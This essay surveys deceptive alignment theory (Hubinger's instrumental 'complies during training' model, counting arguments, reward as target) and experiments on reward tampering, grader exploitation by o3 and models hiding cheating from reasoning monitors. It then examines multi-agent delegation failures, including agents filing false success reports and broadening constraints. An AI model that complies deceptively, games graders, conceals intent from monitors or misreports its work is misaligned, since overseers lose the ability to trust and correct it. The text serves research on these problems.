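Evan Hubinger later explained the difference with three people who follow the Bible, an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather do something else, but obeys because he doesn't want to go to hell.

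A model with a built-in goal gets that goal entirely from the adjustments that training makes to the network, while a pointing or instrumental model can learn what the base objective is from its inputs, as it learns any other fact.

The pointing and instrumental models can behave identically in training. Hubinger and colleagues show this with a small grid in which the base objective is to reach corner A. The engineers run the task five times and can adjust the model only after the first two runs. If the model goes anywhere other than A in those two runs, the adjustment makes it go to A from then on. The table adds a pointing model to their example.

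| Model | Two training rounds | Three later rounds | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants B and goes there at once | B, A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Wants B and complies during training | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |
| Points to the base objective | A, A | A, A, A | 0 |

The last two models score the same in every training round, so training does not favor either one. The instrumental model reaches B three times because it complied first. Even if it could not tell which round it was in, it could gain by going to B at random some of the time.

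This strategy makes sense only if the model represents what training selects for, expects the adjustments to end, and has a goal that extends beyond the next adjustment. Hubinger and colleagues class the result as adversarial Goodhart. The training score is the proxy, and the model exploits it as the cobra breeders exploited the bounty.

### Which of the three is easiest to find

In the edited talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that training will produce the instrumental kind by default. He assumes that training is so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its trainers want. All three kinds then earn perfect scores, so the biases of the training process determine which one results. Researchers do not understand those biases well, so he works through two possibilities.

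In the first, the order in which a model learns things affects where it ends up. The model begins with rough proxies, such as a faulty detector for the gold coins it should collect, and training improves both the proxies and its world-model. To end up with a built-in goal, the model would need perfect proxies before it learned about its own training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because each improvement to a proxy raises the score less than the one before, and most of the early gains come from understanding the world.

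The world-model therefore eventually contains a better account of what training rewards than the proxies provide. The score rises if the model's choices start to depend on that account. This can happen gradually, as a new circuit that consults the world-model gains influence because it leads to better results than the old coin detector.

From then on, the pointer improves along with the world-model. If the model learns to tell real coins from painted ones, it stops pursuing painted coins without anyone having to adjust its goal. With a built-in goal, each such correction would have to come from training.

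The pointer also has to refer to the right thing. Hubinger compares the model to a duckling that has imprinted on a person. The duckling can learn everything about ducks and still follow the person, because its goal refers to what it saw first. A model's goal might similarly refer to whatever a person says, whatever the head of the company says, or whatever number the computer stores. Varied training can distinguish these pointers, but a model with a wrong one scores lower until training finds a better one.

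Training can produce the instrumental model without finding the right pointer. It only has to turn one of the rough proxies into a long-term goal, such as getting coins from now on. A model that has such a goal and understands its training has a reason to act on everything it knows about the base objective. A duckling of this kind would switch to its real mother as soon as it learned that its trainers wanted it to. Hubinger expects training to find this change more easily than the right pointer. After the change, the long-term goal no longer affects the score, so training doesn't push the model to correct it.

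Hubinger's second possibility is that training favors simple solutions and reaches much the same one whatever path it takes. He imagines a model made up of a world-model, a search procedure and a goal. The first two have to be about equally good in every model that scores well, so the difference in description length comes from the goal. A built-in goal must spell out the entire base objective, whereas a pointer only has to specify where to find it. An instrumental model can have the simplest possible long-term goal.

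Suppose the base objective takes 1,000 bits to write out, an adequate pointer takes 60 and a simple long-term goal takes 40. If each extra bit halves a model's chance, these invented numbers make the instrumental model 2²⁰ times (about a million times) as likely as the pointing model. Hubinger does not claim to know the real gap. If it is 10 bits, a modest change to training might be enough to favour the pointing model, but a gap of 10,000 bits might require a completely different training method.

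He says the other models' only advantage is speed. An instrumental model has to work out that complying now serves its goal later, which takes extra computation. But he doubts designers will favour fast models strongly enough. In an experiment with translation models, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

Hubinger calls this account simplified and expects real models to be a mixture of the three kinds. He makes an exception for language models trained only to predict text. Their objective is simple, so training might build it in directly, and he guesses that such models would not be deceptive. Further training on human approval would give them a more complicated target.

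### Counting possible models

Part of Hubinger's case is a counting argument. There is only one way to have exactly the right goal and a few ways to point to it, but almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to comply. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* gives another version. A capable model pursues many things as means and few as ends, so for any given objective, most models that pursue it do so as a means, just as most people who want money want it for something else.

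Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning leads to the false prediction that training should nearly always produce networks that memorize their training data. A network that has learned a real pattern must behave in a specific way on new examples, while one that has only memorized its training data can do almost anything on them, so there are far more ways to memorize than to generalize.

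One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, although almost all the rules that fit those examples get most other sums wrong. There are 100,000,000 possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that fit all the examples is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008.

Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to be nearly perfect on their training images but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at one that classified 98.5 percent of new images correctly.

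In their view, both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities it assigns depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, someone who divides them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a 50 percent chance.

Hubinger objected that the parody wrongly counts every rule that would fit the data, while his own argument counts settings of the network's parameters, or programs. If every program must be exactly 100 bits long, with unused space filled by comments that have no effect, a rule that needs 20 bits leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ programs carry it out. A rule that needs 90 bits has only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such programs. Counted this way, more programs carry out the simple rule for addition than a long list of memorized answers, which agrees with the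 experiment's result.

This answers the parody but leaves the original argument weaker than it first seemed, because the argument can no longer rest on the number of possible goals. It depends instead on how many parameter settings produce each kind of model, which nobody has measured. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a goal that looks simple to a person is simple for a network. They suggest that networks tend to avoid both long chains of reasoning and behaviour that changes sharply after a subtle cue, and an instrumental model would need both.

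Their deeper objection is to the idea that a model has a separate place for its goal. In one of their examples, a hospital's system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, the system would find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits. They conclude that we can infer little about what the whole system pursues from a component labelled "objective".

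If Belrose and Pope are right, their argument applies to pointing models as much as to instrumental ones, since a clean pointer also needs a place in the network where a goal can go. But the hospital's plans are still bad for the patients. Belrose and Pope do not settle which of a model's learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations, the question the three-way division was meant to answer.

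Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming AI they criticize, replied that the counting and simplicity arguments are not the only ones. Both leave out the path that training takes. A model could first acquire a proxy goal and later realize that compliance would serve it, as in the first of Hubinger's two possibilities.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the assumption that a model selected by a training signal will seek that signal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating it than eat the pizza without the reward. He limits his claim to policy-gradient training, a common method that directly adjusts how likely a model is to take each action.

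In its simplest form, the method changes the network's parameters, θ, after each action a in situation s by

α(R − b) ∇ log π(a | s).

The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction that makes the same action more likely in the same situation. R is the reward, b is a typical reward, and α sets the step size. A reward above b therefore makes the action more likely, and a reward below b makes it less likely. The model does not have to observe R or have any concept of it.

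Suppose a robot finds pizza by following the smell and gets a reward. The training update strengthens whatever computation made it follow the smell. If the robot wasn't thinking about the reward counter, the update has no thought about reward to strengthen. Turner concludes that reward shapes the habits of thought that become a model's values, but that reward need not be one of those values.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, notes that the writer Gwern argued the opposite of Turner's view for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that explicitly predicts its future reward and chooses the plan with the highest prediction. Turner's claim does not cover this agent, which is the planner that predicts what its utility module will output.

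Turner and Demski discussed the issue in comments on one of Demski's posts. Demski had pointed out that an agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward comes from doing the task and the hypothesis that it comes from whatever physically produces the reward. The second predicts slightly better, and an agent that acts on it will wirehead. He suggested that trainers could compensate by also giving feedback on how the agent thinks. Turner asked what this had to do with agents that never compare hypotheses about their reward and don't end up caring about reward.

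Demski replied that the problem is much more general than reward. People who judge a model only by its outputs cannot tell whether it has learned what they meant or how to predict their judgments. In terms of Turner's shards, Demski argued that feedback may or may not discourage other shards, but will not discourage one that models the feedback process unless that shard predicts badly. This is the labelling problem again, with the training signal in place of the labels.

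The two positions are compatible because Turner addresses whether a habit of predicting the judge will arise, and Demski addresses what training does to the habit if it arises. In the pizza example, the robot had no such habit, so training had nothing to strengthen. If it did develop one, every correct prediction of the judge would earn a reward and strengthen the habit. Demski's test for any training proposal is whether its designers can explain why such a habit would have little influence in the end.

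Turner has since withdrawn one of his reasons for doubting that the habit would form. He had argued that an agent would settle on its values before it learned that reward existed, much as people come to value their friends before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model learns about reward, training and misbehaving AI from text before its reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore be present when reinforcement learning starts, and it could strengthen them. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He would concede he was wrong if a system trained in the ordinary way chose a higher reward signal over the task more than 70 percent of the time, in varied settings, and tried to influence the signal itself.

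### What trained models have done

The best-known experiment on wrongly learned goals used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained an agent on many levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Putting the coin in random places in about 2 percent of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

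The result confirms that a model can keep its skills and pursue the wrong thing. It does not show that the agent was a mesa-optimizer, because a habit of moving right explains the behaviour without any search. Varying the coin's position was an easy fix, which supports Hubinger's assumption that varied training removes simple proxies. But designers can make this change only if they have noticed that the coin was always in the same place.

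Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built something much closer to a pointer in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Language models often learn from a reward model, a second program trained to predict how people would rate each answer. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit all but five of them.

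The model also exploited the remaining five, though training had never rewarded it for doing so. It behaved as if its goal were to do whatever reward models rate highly, and it filled in the details from what it had read. Separate habits, one for each bias, would not explain why it exploited the unrewarded five. Since the documents were false, the case also shows that the goal's referent can be a mistaken belief about the training signal rather than the signal itself.

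The researchers produced this goal on purpose, so the experiment shows that such a pointer is possible, but not how often one would arise by itself. They also trained the model to keep the goal secret and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This fits Demski's argument that outputs alone may not reveal what a model has learned, although some of the clues the successful teams used came from the model's behaviour.

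An earlier experiment tested whether models would change their own reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to cheat, beginning with flattery. In the last setting, the model could edit the code that calculated its reward, and it did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. Turner treats this as evidence for his view, since the model had already learned to cheat and the reward code was openly available. But the experiment did not test whether the model aimed at reward without tampering, by choosing its actions for the score they would get.

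More recent models exploit their graders much more often. The evaluation organization METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 percent) at one set of research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set. METR suggested the difference might arise because the research tasks let the model see how the scoring worked. In one case, o3 searched the running program for the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, and returned it.

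Turner calls such behaviour specification gaming, in which the model finds an unintended way to produce an output that scores well. He distinguishes this from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. The distinction is useful, but an observer can rarely tell from a single act which of the two is occurring. A model that copies the grader's answer may be pursuing a high score, or it may be following a habit of passing tests in any way available.

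Reading the model's reasoning only partly helps to identify its goal. A sentence such as "to get higher reward, I should do this" could be a loose way of talking about doing well, a phrase picked up from texts about AI, a plan to get reward as a means to some other goal, or a statement of the model's actual goal. Turner concludes that researchers do not yet have a reliable test to tell these apart.

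A model's reasoning can still reveal that it is cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied an OpenAI model that was learning to program and had found ways to pass its tests without writing working code, such as ending the program before the tests could run. A second model that read the first one's reasoning caught 95 percent of these cases, while one that saw only the actions caught 60 percent.

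The researchers then penalized the model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With strong penalties, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. This is a problem for Demski's suggestion that trainers give feedback on how an agent thinks, at least if the feedback is a penalty on written reasoning. Written reasoning is another output, and once it affects the reward, training can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

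## Language-model agents that brief subagents

In one common arrangement of language models, a lead agent receives a user's request and divides the work among subagents, which may run the same model or a cheaper one. Each subagent works from a brief, a written description of its part of the work. The brief is the subagent's pointer to what the user wants. Most managers in hierarchical reinforcement learning could only specify a place to reach, but a lead agent can put anything into a brief, including the user's reasons.

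The lead agent could also pass on the whole conversation, but it usually doesn't. Developers pay for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes. A model's context window also limits how many tokens it can take in at once, and models tend to reason less well as the window fills up.

### What goes into a brief and what comes back

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers research questions by searching the web and a user's files. It works in five steps:

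1. The lead agent studies the question and makes a plan. It saves the plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It writes the briefs. Each one contains an objective, the form the answer should take, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task.
3. Three to five subagents search at the same time, each with its own context window. After each search, a subagent judges the results and decides what to look for next.
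4. Each subagent returns a condensed version of its findings. The lead agent combines them and decides whether more research is needed.
5. A separate agent goes through the finished report and matches its claims to their sources.

A subagent does not receive what the lead agent leaves out of its brief, such as earlier parts of the conversation or the lead agent's reasons for dividing the work. The subagent leaves most of what it has read out of the findings it returns. While the subagents are working, the lead agent cannot redirect them and they cannot coordinate with one another. The lead agent judges the findings when they arrive, but no other agent checks its briefs against the user's request.

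At first, Anthropic let the lead agent write very short briefs, such as an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. Given that brief, one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic therefore told the lead agent to use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten subagents only for complex research.

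On Anthropic's own test of research tasks, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2 percent. For example, the multi-agent system found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

Much of this advantage may come from reading more. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat, so adding subagents nearly quadruples token use. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) found that multi-agent systems read 4 to 220 times as many tokens as single agents across seven datasets, and that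 their advantage in accuracy shrank as the models improved.

### The bird and the background

One day before Anthropic's account appeared, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published nearly the opposite advice. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) imagines a user who wants a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The lead agent asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first subagent misunderstands its task and builds something like Super Mario, and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. Another agent then has to combine the two.

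Copying the user's request into both briefs would help here, but Yan thinks it is not enough in general. The request often comes at the end of a long conversation, and the lead agent may have examined many files before dividing the work. Anything in that conversation or those files can affect what the request means. Yan recommends giving each subagent the full record of what the other agents have done.

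Even then, two subagents working at the same time cannot see each other's choices. One might draw its background in large pixels while the other paints its bird in watercolour. Neither has disobeyed an instruction, because nobody specified a style. In Yan's terms, actions carry implicit decisions, and these decisions can conflict.

Yan's default is a single agent that does everything in order. When its history grows too long, another model can compress it into the main events and decisions. Yan admits that this is hard to get right. It also brings back the original problem, because the compressed history is a brief from the agent to its later self.

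The two companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Anthropic's subagents only gathered information, and overlapping search results do not conflict the way incompatible pieces of code do. Anthropic also warned that multi-agent systems are poorly suited to tasks where all the agents need the same context, such as most coding.

### What changed by 2026

Ten months later, Cognition was using multi-agent systems itself. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still advises against letting several agents write code in parallel, but reports good results when one agent does the writing and others give advice.

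In the simplest case, a second agent reviews a set of code changes that Devin has written, reading only the changes. It finds two bugs per set on average, and about 58 percent of them are severe. The reviewer works best without Devin's history, partly because a shorter context leaves it with less to attend to. But it also lacks the user's instructions, so Devin has to decide which of the reviewer's objections matter. Otherwise, they could lead Devin to do work the user did not want.

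In another arrangement, a cheap model does the work and calls a stronger one when it cannot solve a problem. Cognition got the best results by sending the stronger model a full copy of the cheap model's context. The cheap model still had to detect when to call the stronger one, and Cognition's SWE-1.5 was not good enough at this. Pairs of leading models worked better, because each could delegate the subtasks that the other did better.

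Devin can now also manage other copies of Devin on larger projects. At first, the managers wrote overly detailed briefs about code they did not know well, and assumed the subagents had information that nobody had sent them. The subagents did not pass on discoveries that would have helped the others. Yan says fixing each problem took dedicated work, which continues. All of this is a company's account of its own product, with no controlled comparison for the managers.

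Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Yan notes that it has begun testing a feature that lets its smaller models consult its larger ones. He also mentions its demonstration in which many agents built a roughly 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates code written in C. He argues that such a project has a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

### A hotel with steps

Suppose an office manager spends an hour with a lead agent planning a staff weekend in York. Near the start, she mentions that one colleague uses a wheelchair. They then discuss dates, budgets and restaurants before she asks the agent to book a hotel. The agent briefs a subagent to find hotels with room for 12 people, at no more than £100 per person per night and within 15 minutes' walk of the station, and to return the three cheapest. Four hotels meet these criteria.

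| Hotel | Price per person | Walk from station | Step-free entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £82 | 6 minutes | No |
| B | £86 | 10 minutes | No |
| C | £91 | 12 minutes | No |
| D | £95 | 9 minutes | Yes |

The subagent returns A, B and C, with their prices and distances. The lead agent checks the list against its brief, finds nothing wrong and books hotel A, which the colleague cannot enter.

Remembering the wheelchair when the list arrives would help only a little, because the list omits the one suitable hotel and does not mention steps, which the brief did not ask about. Ramps and lifts cost money, so a list of the cheapest hotels is likely to leave out places that have them, much as maximizing a proxy reduced the omitted features in Neth's model.

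The subagent in York needed only one more sentence, unlike the stair-builder, which could not have computed the whole goal. The subagent may run the same model as the lead agent, and it could have understood the whole plan for the weekend and why a step at the door matters. The lead agent left the sentence out either because reading costs money and takes attention, or because it had lost track of the remark. A large project may still be too much work for one agent, but understanding its purpose takes far less computing than completing it.

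### Three repairs

The lead agent could send the whole conversation, send a reference that the subagent can look up, or let the subagent ask questions. To compare how many tokens these options use, suppose the conversation is 60,000 tokens, a brief is 300, and five subagents are arranging different parts of the weekend. The figures below are invented and count each text once per subagent. They assume that a lookup takes 2,000 tokens and that a question and its answer take 200.

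| Repair | Extra reading for five subagents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send the whole conversation | 300,000 tokens | A subagent overlooks the remark, or two subagents make conflicting choices |
| Send a reference | 10,000 tokens | A subagent does not look it up |
| Let subagents ask | 1,000 tokens, plus the wait | A subagent does not notice that anything is missing |

Sending subagents the whole conversation is the only fix that works even when no one suspects that the brief left something out. But the conversation is 200 times as long as the brief, and a subagent could miss the one remark about the wheelchair among thousands. Yan's reviewer did better with less to read. Sending the whole conversation also doesn't coordinate choices that subagents make at the same time, so the one booking the hotel and the one booking dinner could still pick opposite ends of the city.

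An agent given more context can also reveal it to people who should not have it. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations and held private documents. In one task, a supplier's agent and a client's agent had to settle a claim over a service failure. They agreed on $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about what caused the failure.

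References use far fewer tokens than full copies. At Anthropic, a subagent can save its results, such as a report or a piece of code, as a file and return only a link, so the lead agent doesn't have to retell them and lose details. A lead agent could also give its subagents a link to the conversation, but they would have to follow it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often fail to look for information they could easily get. The agents in their study had a directory of the other agents, but often contacted nobody unless the task stated that another agent held a missing document. One agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" when another agent in its directory had it.

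A specific reference, such as "see the conversation for access needs", would probably work better than a general one. But a lead agent that thought to write this could just as easily have asked the subagent for a hotel without steps.

Asking back uses the fewest tokens, but the lead agent must be able to answer while the subagent is working, which Anthropic's could not do in 2025. It works well when the brief is obviously incomplete. If the brief had been only to book a hotel, the subagent would have had to ask about dates and prices, and the wheelchair might have come up. The actual brief looked complete, so the subagent had no reason to ask. Yan describes a related habit in models that other models consult. When they lack an important file, they tend to make up a theory instead of telling the model that consulted them to read the file and ask again.

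The lead agent could also keep a list of the user's requirements and copy it into every brief. A 100-token list would add only 500 tokens across five subagents. But the agent would have to recognize the remark about the wheelchair as a requirement when the user made it, before anyone had mentioned hotels.

### Counting the failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined records of over 200 runs, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Many later studies use this list. The table gives each group's share of all the failures they found, as reported in the April 2025 version of the paper.

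| Group | Share | Kinds of failure in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | Repeating steps (17.1%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.0%) |
| Coordination between agents | 36.9% | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0%), not asking for clarification (11.7%) |
| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%), checking too little (6.8%), checking wrongly (6.7%) |

Cemri and colleagues compared six systems, which failed at between 41 and 86.7 percent of their tasks. The tasks differed, so these rates do not show which system was best. The systems also ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old models. Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone will not remove the failures, because even an organization of capable people can fail if it is badly designed. They tried clearer role descriptions and a different structure, which raised the performance of ChatDev,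 a simulated software company, by up to 15.6 percent. They considered this insufficient.

The percentages depend on both the sample and the definitions. When three people first labelled the same five runs, their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They revised the definitions until agreement reached 0.88. A later edition covers 1,642 runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same list and reports failure to ask for clarification at 6.8 percent instead of 11.7.

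The hotel booking is hard to place on this list because the subagent obeyed its instructions and the lead agent did not refuse to share anything. Withholding information accounts for under 2 percent of the failures, but a remark that the lead agent forgot to pass on is hard to detect in a record unless somebody compares each brief with the whole conversation.

Shekkizhar and colleagues do have a category for it, called scope distortion. They report that delegated tasks frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened the original constraints, such as a maximum price or a requirement to get approval first, and that agents then did things nobody had authorized. Their agents used 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem persists in models newer than those Cemri and colleagues studied. They don't report failure rates. Their agents worked for different parties, so a lead agent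 with its own subagents may do better.

Even a low rate of loss would matter in a long chain. If each requirement independently had a 95 percent chance of surviving each hand-off, ten requirements would all survive one hand-off about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰) and three hand-offs about 21 percent of the time (0.95³⁰).

### Reports of success

The lead agent knows about a subagent's work mainly from the subagent's report, which can be wrong. In one negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, an agent reported that the terms were "Approved and filed", but its lead found no record of an approval. Other agents claimed they had no access to something they could reach. One reported that it had no web access because its browser was switched off, though it could have fetched pages with simple commands. When other agents believe such a report, no agent tries again to get access.

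An agent can make a false report without reasoning about its grader. It may mistake a plan for a finished action, or repeat what another agent told it. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that when an agent wrongly says a document is missing, an observer needs the logs of the agent's actions to tell whether it was mistaken or lying.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent accepted text that another agent had quoted from the web and reported four separate outlets with no contradictions, though it had opened none of them. Checks happened only where the system forced them, for example by automatically comparing two results and rejecting them if they differed.

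Other studies describe similar problems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines a forecasting system whose later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. *MAESTRO* (2026) notes that failed runs often finish without an error message, and that AI judges disagree about what went wrong in the same run. In *MASIF* (2026), an AI judge searched 1,828 runs for one type of failure. Two people rechecked 45 of those runs and found 21 cases it had missed.

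Checking every report would still not be enough. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that a system can fail because of how its parts interact, even when every part works as designed, so somebody also has to check the whole. In York, the list of hotels was accurate and the booking went through, but the weekend did not suit one of the guests.

### Delegation by contract

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes stricter rules for handing over work. It argues that delegating means more than dividing a task, because someone must also have the authority to act and be accountable for the result. Under its central rule, contract-first decomposition, an agent should hand over a task only if it can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective or complex to verify, or verifying it would take too many resources,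 the agent should keep dividing the task until it can verify each piece.

The two sides also agree in advance on how often the subagent reports and who may inspect its work. The contract protects both of them, so a subagent can renegotiate if circumstances change and gets compensation if the task is cancelled. The lead agent can replace a subagent partway through, but has to account for the overhead of switching. The agents skip this procedure for simple, low-risk tasks, because negotiating and checking could take more effort than the task is worth.

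Another proposal, from Tomašev and colleagues, is that agents should notice when a request is permissible but ambiguous, and then question it or ask for a person to confirm it. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations, where it means the range of orders that people carry out without thinking. A model may likewise comply with any request that does not trigger its safety rules. In a chain of such agents, a small misunderstanding at the top passes all the way down.

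The paper supports these proposals with research on management, aviation and medicine, and with known weaknesses of language models. It does not test the framework. In aviation, for example, a large difference in rank can stop a junior colleague from raising a concern, and the paper suggests that a model's tendency to agree could have the same effect.

Findings from real systems are relevant to these proposals. Anthropic had trouble with short briefs, which supports a fuller specification, and its rules on effort resemble the exemption for simple tasks. The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied checked one another only when the system required it, so it seems sensible to make verification part of the contract. But Cognition's managers did worse when they prescribed too much about code they did not know well. If models rarely ask questions by default, developers will have to train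 or prompt them to challenge a brief.

*Maat* (2026) describes a system that applies part of this idea by using ordinary code, rather than another model, to check the output at each hand-off. The code confirms, for example, that every required field is present and that names stay the same from one agent to the next. The paper matches these checks to failures on the list by Cemri and colleagues, but describes the match as conceptual and does not claim that the checks solve them all.

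Contract-first decomposition can only enforce the requirements that someone writes into the contract. The brief for the York hotel would satisfy it, because a price and a walking distance are both verifiable, and hotel A would pass. Dividing tasks until every piece is easy to verify could even make it more likely that requirements are left out. In the Flappy Bird example, a test can show that the bird moves and the pipes appear, but neither piece includes the requirement that they look right together.

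One agent that had read the whole conversation could check the finished plan against it before anyone paid for anything. Only that agent would need to read the 60,000 tokens, instead of all five subagents. It could not learn from the list of hotels whether hotel A had steps, but it would have a reason to find out because it had read the conversation.
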